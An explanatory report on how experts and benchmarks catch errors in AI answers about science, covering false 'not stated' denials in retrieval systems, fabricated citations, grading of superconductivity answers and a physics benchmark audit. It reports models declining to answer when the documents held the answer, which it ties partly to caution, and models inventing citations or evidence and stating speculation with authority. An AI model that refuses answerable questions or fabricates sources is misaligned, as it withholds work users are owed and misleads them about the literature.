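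*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) also separates incomplete answers from true answers that miss the question. In one example, a system asked to summarise the facts of a defendant's crimes replied that she had been found guilty of homicide and sentenced to life imprisonment, but did not mention that she had tampered with her business partner's brakes. Physics answers that give the wrong quantity, discussed below, have a similar fault.

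### "Not explicitly stated"

The most deceptive faulty answers in the study looked like honest admissions of ignorance. One expert asked what type of microphone architecture the engineers had developed for an array. The system replied that this "is not explicitly stated in the provided context", although the whole purpose of the paper was to explain the architecture. It gave a similar reply about the difference in noise between two arrangements of wing flaps, which the expert said "was the entire point of the paper".

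These replies are false abstentions that also mislead the reader about the paper. A reader told "I can't answer" is still free to look elsewhere, but a false denial that the paper contains the information may persuade them not to bother.

Experts may even reward a false denial. Most of those in the second phase preferred a system that acknowledged its limits, and one called it "a very virtuous response" when the system said that it couldn't read some figures. That praise was deserved, but a false denial sounds the same, and only someone who knows the paper can tell the difference. When asked whether methods in some papers could solve problems in others, the same system gave such a generic reply that the expert thought it should have said "I don't know".

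Martin-Boyle and colleagues class false denials as retrieval failures, a type of system failure in which the search doesn't supply the text the model needs. If that is what happened, the model's statement was literally true, because the 60 sentences it received didn't contain the answer. But the reader, who sees only the question and the reply, would naturally take the statement to be about the paper.

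But they also suggest that the system failed to recognise the answer in text it had retrieved, which would be a fault in the model, not the search. They chose an open system partly to trace errors to their source, but they don't say which of the two explanations applied to these replies.

Leung and colleagues' examples show that a false denial can begin at several points before the model writes anything. These systems divide documents into short passages, search for relevant ones, rank them and give the best to the model. In one case, dividing the document cut off the statement that a travel company had introduced an online booking platform, and the system answered that the platform "is not specified". In another, the system found the passage with a defendant's prison term but ranked it too low to give to the model, and answered that the term wasn't mentioned.

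A model may also deny having information that it has received. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) removed the search step by giving 15 models documents about invented companies and people. For 54 questions, asked in both Japanese and English, the documents contained everything needed for the answer, mixed with irrelevant material. Claude Sonnet 4 still declined to answer 25.9% of the time, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 2.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. Models often declined when a large table had been split into pieces and shuffled. This may be relevant to the NASA system, which told one expert that a paper didn't provide numerical results, although they were in a table on page 8.

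With 54 questions, small differences between the models in LIT-RAGBench mean little, and none of the models is newer than 2025. Still, Claude Sonnet 4 was also the best at declining when the documents really lacked the answer, which suggests that some false denials are a side effect of caution. Models found answers far more easily in the short documents that Şenol and colleagues used. False denials are probably more likely when the evidence is long or fragmented.

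The second phase provides little evidence of how readily experts notice false denials, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues left system failures out of the checklist. They thought that identifying these failures required knowledge of language models. Finding the cause of a false denial does require it, but researchers can easily tell when an answer wrongly says that something is missing from their own paper. The checklist could have included a question about this. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest automating part of the check by having a program search the source for relevant passages whenever an answer says that information is missing.

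### What the experts overlooked

The next table shows, for some of the faults, how many of the ten experts reported each one in the second phase, first when they commented freely and then with the checklist. A zero in the last column evidently means that the experts found no new examples of that fault, not that it had disappeared.

| Fault | Commenting freely | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper's content | 10 | 0 |
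| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Too many words | 8 | 0 |
| Answering a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Ignoring a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Inventing page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Fabricating citations or parts of them | 1 | 8 |

Experts were good at noticing scientific errors but poor at noticing false citation details, such as wrong authors, journals, dates or DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). Only one expert reported false citation details without prompting, and the example given is of someone who happened to see errors in their own name. With the checklist, eight experts found them, although Martin-Boyle and colleagues name only five of the eight in the text.

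Every expert had read the answers once before using the checklist, and no comparison group read them twice without it, so some of the improvement may come from the second reading. But the checklist probably explains why many more experts noticed citation faults, since the increase was two experts at most for most other faults. The checklist included a direct question about whether the authors, year, title, publication and DOI were all correct.

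Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that many experts didn't know that models invent citations, and that checking citations takes time. It also requires different knowledge from checking technical content. An engineer can see at once that an equation is wrong, but few people know the DOIs of their own papers. The experts found the full checklist tiring, so a shorter one covering only the faults people tend to miss might be more useful.

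### Fourteen kinds of false citation

Experts don't need to check citation details themselves if a program can do it reliably. To test such programs, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, assembled 2,526 real and false references, mostly in machine learning. They divide the false ones into 14 types, grouped by how much work a person would need to detect them:

| Work needed | Types of fault |
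|---|---|
| One simple check | A DOI that leads nowhere; a nonexistent journal or conference; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; a date in the future |
| Comparing several details | An invented title with real authors; the wrong journal or conference; the wrong authors; a preprint cited as a published paper; a real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; missing authors |
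| Closer investigation | A title that is wrong by a word or two; a realistic reference to a paper that doesn't exist; a preprint with the wrong publication and year |

They also sorted 72 false references found in real papers. Forty were entirely invented but had realistic details, so a reader can't detect them just by looking. Peer reviewers miss fabricated citations too. The company GPTZero found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

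Automatic checkers, by contrast, flag too many genuine references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false references but also flagged 15.4% of the genuine ones. Suppose that 20 references out of 1,000 are false, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. The model would flag about 18 of these and about 151 genuine ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. With database search, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of false references, up from 83.7%, but flagged 47.8% of genuine ones. It tended to treat a reference as false if even one database had no record of it.

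Opinions also differ on whether a real paper cited with the wrong journal counts as a hallucination. The NASA schema counts it as one because parts of the citation are false. Kim and colleagues found that excluding such cases changed which checker ranked first.

A citation can also be accurate in every detail and still mislead the reader about the paper's content. According to *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), recent models often overstate how fully a cited paper answers a research question. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Asking models directly seems to help them notice these errors, much as the checklist helped the NASA experts.

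### Limits of the schema

Mixtral 8x7B is small and old by current standards. Studies of out-of-date models are fairly common. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, counted 185 papers from 2026, out of 3,868, in which the most capable model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. A current model that could read whole papers, including the figures, would probably make fewer of the errors in the NASA study and might make different ones. The categories could still be useful, but their frequencies are not a reliable guide to newer systems.

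The ten experts in the second phase were also a narrow group, all working in science and engineering at NASA Langley. Some asked difficult questions to test the system's limits, and one wrote misleading questions to see whether it would simply agree. Even a careful count of the faults would therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues count the errors in each category and show how the mix varies across 11 types of question, but their percentages are shares of error labels, not of answers. For example, they write that methodological questions were incorrect or incomplete "in 59% of cases", but those two categories made up 59% of the labels attached to such answers. Some question types also had very few questions. System failures account for 30% of the labels for numerical questions, but the study included only five of these questions.

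### Correct content that the experts left out

The NASA experts judged what was wrong or missing in a model's answer. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, also looked for correct content missing from their own experts' answers. The study covered 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and four models read each paper and answered questions about its methods, limitations and evidence.

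The researchers combined the three experts' answers into a single reference answer for each of 75 question-and-paper pairs. They compared each model's answer with the reference answer by hand. If a model had included something the experts hadn't, the researchers checked the original paper to see whether it was true. The table shows how many of the 75 answers contained each kind of difference.

| Model | Left out something the experts included | Added something false | Added something correct that the experts left out |
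|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |

All four models left something out of at least 85% of their answers. Each answer had to match everything that three experts had written between them. The experts often chose different points, especially about methods and limitations, so a fourth expert would probably have left things out too. The combined reference answers were also incomplete, since the models' answers included correct content that they lacked in 68% to 83% of cases.

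A marker who grades a model against an expert's answer without checking the paper could easily mistake correct extra content for fabrication. The experts in the NASA study could judge extra content directly because they had written the papers, but the schema has no label for a useful point that the expert hadn't expected. Its labels for extra content, such as "superfluous" and "verbose", are all negative.

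The counts don't show how valuable the additions were. The models' longer answers gave them more chances to include something new. Many additions were just further details of a procedure, but a few were important points that the experts had missed. Kokkas and colleagues judged most of the models' omissions to be minor too, but the models often failed to comment on sample size, which can greatly affect how much weight a study deserves.

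Among other errors, GPT-5 Nano wrongly said that a paper lacked appropriate controls and treated this as a critical flaw. The NASA team would probably have called this false denial a retrieval failure, but Kokkas and colleagues count it among hallucinations and distortions. Their models received each paper in full, so a failed search can't have been the cause.

A human reviewer found 13 contradictions in the papers, such as conflicting figures. When given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash detected only one of them, and the other two models detected none. When the researchers supplied just the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11. Kokkas and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the length of the papers. That is plausible, but selecting the passages also made the task easier by showing the models where to look.

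## Superconductivity: grading answers where experts disagree

When specialists disagree on a question, there is no reference answer they would all accept, so an engineer can't check a model's answer just by reading a paper. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied questions of this kind in high-temperature superconductivity. A panel of 12 specialists in the field wrote 67 questions and a rubric (a set of marking criteria), then graded the answers of six systems.

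In an ordinary superconductor such as lead, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, which carry current without resistance. Copper oxides, or cuprates, can superconduct at up to about −140 °C, which is too warm for this theory to explain. Since the discovery of superconductivity in cuprates in 1986, physicists have published thousands of measurements and several competing theories of what binds the electrons.

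Doping a material means changing its composition to add or remove electrons. One much-discussed idea is that cuprates may have a quantum critical point at a certain level of doping, where one state of matter would give way to another at absolute zero. Fluctuations between the two states could explain some of the strange behaviour of cuprates, perhaps including their superconductivity.

### The systems and the rubric

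Four of the systems searched the open web: ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced 1.5 Pro. The other two used a curated collection of papers. They were NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, and a custom system that could also retrieve figures.

The researchers started with 15 review articles recommended by experts, gathered the papers those articles cited and added 28 recent papers. A language model then classified 1,726 of the 3,279 papers as experimental, based on their titles and abstracts.

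The rubric had five graded criteria:

| Criterion | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Balance | Gives several points of view where researchers disagree |
| Comprehensiveness | Leaves out no known experimental facts |
| Succinctness | Is brief and clear |
| Evidence | Relies on trustworthy experiments and cites them |
| Images | Shows relevant measurements (graded for two systems only) |

Experts gave each answer 2 (good), 1 (OK) or 0 (bad) on each criterion and could add comments. Nine experts graded the text, each taking some of the questions, and two graded the images. They didn't know which system had written which answer, but they could probably have guessed in some cases, because NotebookLM's answers refer to "the provided sources". The researchers used a grade only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and criterion.

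The study measures completeness, which most of the tests described earlier handle badly. None of the criteria is simply whether the answer is true, and the rubric has no category for admitting ignorance, so the study can't show how often the systems fabricated answers or declined to give them.

### Which systems did best

NotebookLM came first for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. Guo and colleagues show the averages only in a chart, but they also give p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the two systems were equally good. The table compares NotebookLM with each of the other systems. Because the comparisons use matched grades, a smaller p-value generally means a system was further behind NotebookLM.

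| NotebookLM compared with | Balance | Comprehensiveness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom system | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | under 0.0001 |
| Gemini | under 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| ChatGPT | under 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity | under 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| Claude | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that answering from curated papers improves quality, particularly comprehensiveness and evidence. The results for NotebookLM fit this, but those for the custom system mostly don't. It used the same papers, yet it was not significantly more or less comprehensive than any web system. Judging by the last column, it did worse on evidence than Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity but better than Claude. Guo and colleagues attribute the custom system's results to its simple text search.

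The instructions may also have helped NotebookLM. The researchers gave it a glossary and told it to summarise the major points of view, prefer experimental sources and assume that the reader had a PhD in physics. The custom system's instructions also mentioned different points of view. The article describes no such instructions for the web systems, so NotebookLM's lead in giving balanced answers may be partly due to its instructions.

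Guo and colleagues describe NotebookLM as marginally more succinct than the web systems, but in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, two of their co-authors, Venugopalan and Kim (2026), call it the least succinct of the six. The second account seems more likely, because when asked for a concise answer about the quantum critical point, NotebookLM described three perspectives and analysed how they were related before answering.

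### One question and ten expected points

That question was "What is the evidence supporting the quantum critical point scenario of cuprates?" The panel listed ten pieces of evidence that a comprehensive answer should include. The table sorts them by how well the published answers from NotebookLM and the custom system covered each one.

| Coverage | Expected evidence |
|---|---|
| Clear in both answers | A peak in specific heat at low temperature; electrical resistance that stays proportional to temperature down to low temperatures |
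| Touched on in at least one | A jump in the number of charge carriers; a change in the range of states open to electrons, from separate "arcs" to a full surface; a sharp rise in the electrons' effective mass; X-ray measurements of how far ordered patterns extend |
| In neither | A peak in the Hall number, an estimate of charge carriers made with a magnetic field; responses that depend on the ratio of frequency to temperature; kinks in ultrasound measurements; a large voltage produced by a temperature difference |

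Some of the missing evidence was in papers that both systems had. A search for similar wording didn't find these papers because they didn't mention quantum critical points by name, but a physicist would know that their measurements were relevant.

NotebookLM also gave a piece of evidence that wasn't on the panel's ten-point list, a limit on how fast electrons scatter. A marker who only ticked off the listed points would have given no credit for it, which is a drawback of grading from such a list.

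### Why omissions are hard to catch

On a disputed subject, an answer that is correct but incomplete can leave the reader with a false belief. For example, an answer might say, "In cuprates, resistance is often proportional to temperature, and specific heat peaks at a certain doping. Both are signs of a quantum critical point." Each sentence is defensible, but a student could easily conclude that physicists had settled whether cuprates have a quantum critical point. The custom system's actual answer avoided this by adding that the expected growth in magnetic order is absent from many cuprates.

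A program that checks each sentence against a source won't detect that an answer has left out other theories, because nothing in the text is false. A reader who doesn't already know those theories won't notice either. Several experts found that answers improved when they asked follow-up questions, but a newcomer may not know what to ask.

The question asked only for evidence supporting the theory, and none of the panel's ten points is evidence against it. A system could therefore have covered all ten and still scored poorly for balance.

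However, giving more points of view doesn't always improve an answer. One question was about pairing symmetry, which describes how the binding between paired electrons varies with direction. NotebookLM, the system with the best grades, correctly concluded that the evidence strongly favours a form called d-wave. But it also presented an older proposal for some cuprates, s-wave pairing, without making clear that later papers in its own collection had overturned it. This made a largely settled question look more open than it was. NotebookLM fabricated evidence too, claiming that neutron scattering had provided evidence on the question, although that technique doesn't measure pairing symmetry and none of the cited papers mentioned it. Two of its references weren't about cuprates.

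The systems did best on questions with a definite numerical answer. All six gave satisfactory answers when asked at what doping a particular change occurs in one cuprate. The experts found that, on harder questions, the systems often presented speculation as consensus, in an authoritative tone. The web systems also cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints.

The systems also handled images poorly. One question was about the size of vortices, the small whirlpools of current that a magnetic field creates in a superconductor. The experts wanted a particular image showing that vortices are about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres) across, but neither of the two systems that supplied images found it. The custom system chose figures largely by their captions and couldn't read values from the figures.

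### A small panel and old systems

The same panel recommended the review articles, wrote the questions and the rubric, and graded the answers, so its members' idea of a complete answer influenced every stage. The panel members are also authors of the article. Many of the other authors work at Google, which makes NotebookLM, although hiding the systems' names reduces the risk of bias.

Guo and colleagues reply that very few people can judge answers at this level, and that they chose experts with differing views. This is a good reason to use a small panel, but not to omit inter-rater agreement from the article. Agreement matters more here than in most of the other studies, because supporters of rival theories might give the same answer different grades for balance. A second panel could check this by regrading a sample of the answers.

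The systems answered the questions in December 2024, and newer systems have since replaced them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of the experts had already noticed better text from newer models before the article was finished. The ranking now has little practical use. The questions and rubric are still useful, but each new test would need the same scarce experts.

### Extracting consensus from 18,000 papers

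If experts are scarce, a language model might be able to work out from the literature which theories physicists support. To test this, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, took about 180,000 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, nearly 18,000 in all. A topic-sorting program and a group of experts identified nine proposed mechanisms, including atomic vibrations, magnetic fluctuations and waves of electric charge. GPT-5 mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive).

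The model found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers, averaging 1.79 mechanisms per paper. The patterns were plausible. For example, support for magnetic fluctuations and strong interactions between electrons rose rapidly after the discovery of cuprates, and the leading theory varied by family of materials.

Cheng and colleagues also calculated a weighted score for each paper:

weighted score = Z × O × C × average of e^(−0.05 × age)

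O is the original score, C is the number of citations and Z is a constant. The average is over the paper's techniques, and "age" is the number of years between a technique's introduction and 2026. Suppose two papers have equal scores and citations, but one uses a technique from 1986 and the other a technique from 2006. Their last factors are e^(−2), or 0.14, and e^(−1), or 0.37, so the second paper counts about 2.7 times as much. A paper with 1,000 citations counts ten times as much as one with 100.

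This weighting raised the support for charge waves in cuprates. The increase is hard to interpret, because a citation may criticise the paper it cites and an old technique may be decisive. According to the superconductivity panel's article, early experiments can be especially important to experts even if their methods are classic, but the formula gives them less weight.

To test the method's stability, the researchers reworded the instructions and the abstracts, changed the randomness of the output and tried other OpenAI models on 50 papers. The ranking of the mechanisms changed little, and the largest differences were between models. But stable scores can still be wrong, and the article doesn't report how well the scores match experts' readings of the same papers. Cheng and colleagues say that complete consensus is hard to reach even among themselves.

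Another weakness of the scale is that it measures only support. It has no negative scores, so a paper that disproves a mechanism may count the same as one that doesn't discuss it. The results are therefore better evidence of which theories have been popular than of which have survived criticism. Cheng and colleagues accept that their method can't settle the dispute or fully separate findings from authors' interpretations. The method could still help a reader notice that an answer has left out a major theory.

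### "Nobody knows" and "I don't know"

When a model says "I don't know", it makes a claim about itself. "Nobody knows" is a claim about the science, which needs evidence and can be false. The best reply depends on the situation:

| Situation | Best reply |
|---|---|
| The answer exists, but the model lacks it | "I don't know" |
| Nobody has found the answer | "Nobody knows", with what researchers have established so far |
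| Researchers support rival answers | The main views and the evidence for each |
| The question assumes something false | A correction of the assumption |

Only the first of these replies is an admission of ignorance as defined earlier. A correct "nobody knows" is a substantive answer, and a grading scheme that counts it as an abstention gives the model no credit for knowing the state of the field. A false "nobody knows" can mislead a reader just as the false denials in the NASA study can.

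An answer of "nobody knows" also needs a date, and it now has to specify the material and exactly what remains unknown. It was a fair summary of the mechanism in cuprates when the six systems gave their answers. According to Engineers Online's *Het mysterie van hoge-temperatuur-supergeleiding ontrafeld* (2026), researchers identified the mechanism of high-temperature superconductivity in October 2026, but only for one family of materials. That month, McRae's *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (2026) and the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* (2026) reported evidence that superconductivity in cuprates competes with another state of matter. A December review by a different group, *A layer-number perspective on high-temperature superconductivity in the BSCCO family* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), treats another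 basic question as unresolved: why the transition temperature in one cuprate family rises with the number of copper-oxide layers, up to about three.

Current models can often identify a question as open, but their ordinary answers often don't make this clear. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* tested six leading systems on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a yes-or-no judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but its ordinary answers stated this plainly for only 8%. The gap was at least 30 percentage points for all six systems.

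Not all of the other 92% of Astra's answers were wrong. Models rarely claimed that somebody had already answered the question. More often, they acknowledged that it was open but said related work had answered most of it. Closely related papers seem to be partly responsible, because replacing the closest one with a paper on the same general topic reduced hedging across the six systems from 61% to 33%. Telling models to begin with their judgement helped only a little, since the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered. Building the answer from the model's separate judgement and its checks of the cited papers raised Astra's share of clear statements to 95%.

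Models can also give substantive answers to questions about things that don't exist. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested the model Jev on 162 multiple-choice medical questions for which the correct option was "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev chose that option for 17 of them (10.5%), and GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6%. On the 100 questions about a fictional organ, Jev chose a substantive answer 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. "None of the above" seems a reasonable reply about an organ that doesn't exist, so counting it as a failure makes Jev's result look worse than it is. Neither model had any warning that some questions were unanswerable.

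### Marks out of ten

The superconductivity rubric has a single middle grade, "OK". A finer scale might seem better for partial answers, and Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) used one in their study of fringe physics, *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They asked eleven questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism. They compared ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 with a version instructed to treat ten fringe papers on each subject as authoritative. Two physicists marked each answer out of ten for correctness.

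Ordinary ChatGPT received marks between 6 and 10, while the fringe version received marks at or near zero. This gap mostly reflects the choice of systems. Ordinary ChatGPT generally followed mainstream physics and the fringe version had instructions not to, so few answers were likely to fall in between. The gap is therefore weak evidence that a middle category is unnecessary.

Many answers in the upper group are also imperfect. Collins and colleagues give intermediate marks to answers that are partly correct, imprecise or incomplete, or that state correct facts but misinterpret them. Only two of ordinary ChatGPT's 22 marks were 10. The other 20 all count as "partial" if the term covers any mark between 0 and 10, but only two do if it covers marks from 4 to 6. The size of a middle category therefore depends heavily on where researchers set its boundaries.

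The physicists disagreed most when marking ChatGPT's answer to whether a deeper law of physics can explain the fine-structure constant, a question with no known answer. The expert answer was "we don't know yet". ChatGPT replied that nobody had explained it yet but that a deeper theory probably could. One physicist gave this 6 and the other gave it 10, while their marks for ordinary ChatGPT's other answers never differed by more than two points. They may have disagreed about whether "probably" was justified, but the 6 could equally mean that something was missing. Separate marks for false claims, omissions and overconfidence would have made the reason clear.

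## Physics: errors by the model and errors by the test

A physics problem with one number or formula as its answer should be easier to mark than a question about rival theories of cuprates. In 2026, leading models scored badly on several sets of such problems, while physicists who used the same models in their work found them very capable. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a group led from Yale University, investigated this mismatch in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They had physicists review answers, questions and reference solutions from six benchmarks, and found that the tests were at fault far more often than the model.

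### Three labels in a fixed order

Each case received one of three labels. A benchmark error is a defective question or a wrong reference answer. A grader error is a correct answer that the grader rejected. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference answer.

The auditors first checked the question and the reference answer, and if either was defective, they recorded a benchmark error. If both were sound, they checked the model's answer. They attributed the error to the grader if that answer was correct and to the model if it was not.

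This order hides some of the model's mistakes. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, the reference answer is 10 and the model answers 15. The auditors would record a benchmark error, although the model was wrong too.

The auditors selected questions differently across the benchmarks. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each question, and the auditors reviewed only the questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the model had one attempt at each question, and the auditors reviewed only the rejections. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers. They covered all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of the 70 in CritPt, because the team lacked experts in some subfields.

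| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | School to Physics Olympiad level | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Advanced textbook and exam problems | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate exercises | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | Research-level challenges | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
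| CMT-Benchmark | Theory of solids and other condensed matter | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

### What the 6% measures

GPT-5.6-Sol made only 19 of the 308 errors, or 6%. This doesn't mean that it gets 6% of physics questions wrong, because the 308 cases are not a sample of its answers. For the first four benchmarks, they are answers that a grader had already rejected. For the last two, the total excludes grader errors because nobody outside the original projects could see how each answer had been marked.

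Allowing five attempts also excludes many ordinary mistakes from the audit. If the model got a question wrong four times and right the fifth time, the question never reached the auditors. In HLE-Physics, 116 questions remained after the audit, and the auditors had found model errors on eight of them, about 7%. But when GPT-5.6-Sol answered the same 116 questions four times each, 21% of its answers were wrong. It solved 91% of the questions at least once, so many of its wrong answers were to questions it sometimes got right, and the five-attempt rule would have missed these.

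The labels are less certain than the totals suggest. Physics PhD students reviewed the answers for the first four benchmarks. Two of them independently labelled 196 of the 250 rejected answers and agreed on 140, or 71%. A third reviewer settled the rest. Ansari and colleagues don't report a kappa. If each reviewer used the labels in the same proportions as the final count, chance agreement would be about 47% and kappa about 0.46, which is only moderate agreement.

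Most of the disagreements (34 of 56) were about whether to blame the question or the grader, which doesn't affect the count of model errors. The other 22 were about whether the model was at fault. The final count for these four benchmarks was only 12 model errors, so it depends heavily on how the third reviewers decided those 22 cases. The reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have pushed them towards the same label. The broad finding would probably still hold, since even adding all 22 cases to the 12 would give 34 model errors, a small share of 250.

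### A rope tension and a missing convention

One grader error comes from a PHYBench problem about four identical balls. Three of them touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them, and the fourth rests on top. Each has weight P, and the question asks for the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), while the reference answer was (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that they are equal:

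P/(3√6) = √6 P/(3 × 6) = (√6/18)P

Both come to about 0.136P. PHYBench's grader scores an answer by how far its expression is from the reference expression, with partial credit for near matches, and it gave this answer zero.

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both mark answers by fixed rules, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. In one PRISM-Physics problem, about a diver slowing down in water, the model's answers to all four parts matched the reference except for details such as writing (bV₀/m)t instead of bV₀t/m, but the grader rejected them. HLE-Physics uses a model judge, which handles rewritten formulas better. It still rejected a correct formula for the force between the ends of a polymer, apparently because the answer used a minus sign to show that the force was attractive.

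The clearest benchmark error is in CritPt. Challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical model of quantum spins arranged in a honeycomb pattern. It asks for the energy of the lowest-energy states to three decimal places, with the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins set to 1. But physicists write spins in two ways, either as Pauli matrices (σ) or as spin operators (S), where S = σ/2. Each term in the energy multiplies two spins together:

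S × S = (σ/2) × (σ/2) = (σ × σ)/4

The energy under one convention is therefore four times the energy under the other, and the question didn't say which to use. The auditor fixed the question by writing out the energy formula in full.

A physicist faced with the original wording could give both energies, or give one and name the convention. Either reply would be more useful than a bare number. But a grader that compares one number with a reference answer can't give credit for the explanation, and may mark a correct result wrong because the question's author assumed the other convention. Fixing the wording makes the score fairer, but it also removes a chance to see whether the model states its assumptions.

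Other benchmark errors were simple slips. An HLE-Physics question asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. According to the reviewer, the question's author derived the right expression but got the final arithmetic wrong.

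Such faults occur even in carefully prepared tests. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each CritPt challenge, yet the auditors found defects in 21 of the 56 they examined.

### Scores after correction

Ansari and colleagues removed the defective questions from the first four benchmarks. In CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they repaired the defective questions where they could and removed only three. They then tested the models again, using a model judge for all six benchmarks. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's scores. Each is an average over four attempts at each question, except the original CritPt score, which is an average of five.

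| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

The other models improved too. On HLE-Physics, Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.0% to 75.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41.0% to 64.9%.

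These increases have different causes. On HLE-Physics, the auditors removed 86 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt in the audit run. If it also scored nothing on them in the original test, removing them alone would raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%, enough to account for the whole increase. On PHYBench, removing the 13 defective questions could raise the score only from 26.5% to about 30%, so nearly all the improvement comes from better marking.

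CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison, because the researchers used the same grader before and after the repairs and kept 49 of the 50 questions. Most of that increase must come from the repairs, though the two scores are for differently worded questions. Ansari and colleagues say the repairs only corrected errors or stated necessary assumptions and didn't make the physics easier. That is a matter of judgement, especially as only one specialist reviewed each question.

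The rise on CritPt is the hardest to interpret. The original 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs the problems without an agent harness (software that lets a model use tools). Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol tools and marked its answers against their own experts' solutions, because the official ones are secret. The model scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges before any repairs. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, and suspect faults in the original grader like those on PHYBench. This may be right, but the tools could explain part of the gap, and the figures don't separate the effect of the tools from that of the grading. CritPt's developers have since released a revised version.

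The corrected sets may still contain faults. In the first four benchmarks, nobody audited the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer from GPT-5.6-Sol. If the model's answer and the reference answer contained the same mistake, the question stayed in the test. Auditing only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed also gives it a slight advantage over the other models, because a defective question would have stayed in the test if Fable 5 had lost a mark on it but GPT-5.6-Sol had not.

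For someone deciding whether to rely on GPT-5.6-Sol, the corrected scores are still a better guide than the 6%. They imply that it was wrong in 5% to 21% of its attempts, depending on the benchmark.

### Questions the model kept missing

After the corrections, the judge still accepted fewer than two of GPT-5.6-Sol's four answers on 45 of the 462 remaining questions. Nineteen were from HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe three kinds of failure among them.

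In the first, the model did the physics correctly but returned a related quantity instead of the one requested. An HLE-Physics question asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of three vacuum diagrams. These diagrams are a way of organising calculations in quantum field theory, and a symmetry factor corrects for counting the same arrangement more than once. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128. The answer should have been their sum:

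48 + 16 + 128 = 192

It instead added their reciprocals:

1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 = 35/384, or about 0.09

A likely reason is that physicists normally divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so calculations usually use the reciprocals. In another case, about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits, all four attempts used the wavelength that the question's instructions excluded.

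This resembles the question redirection that the NASA experts noticed in answers about their papers, but it is easier to miss in a calculation. A reader who checked the three symmetry factors would find them all correct, and would notice the error only by rereading the question.

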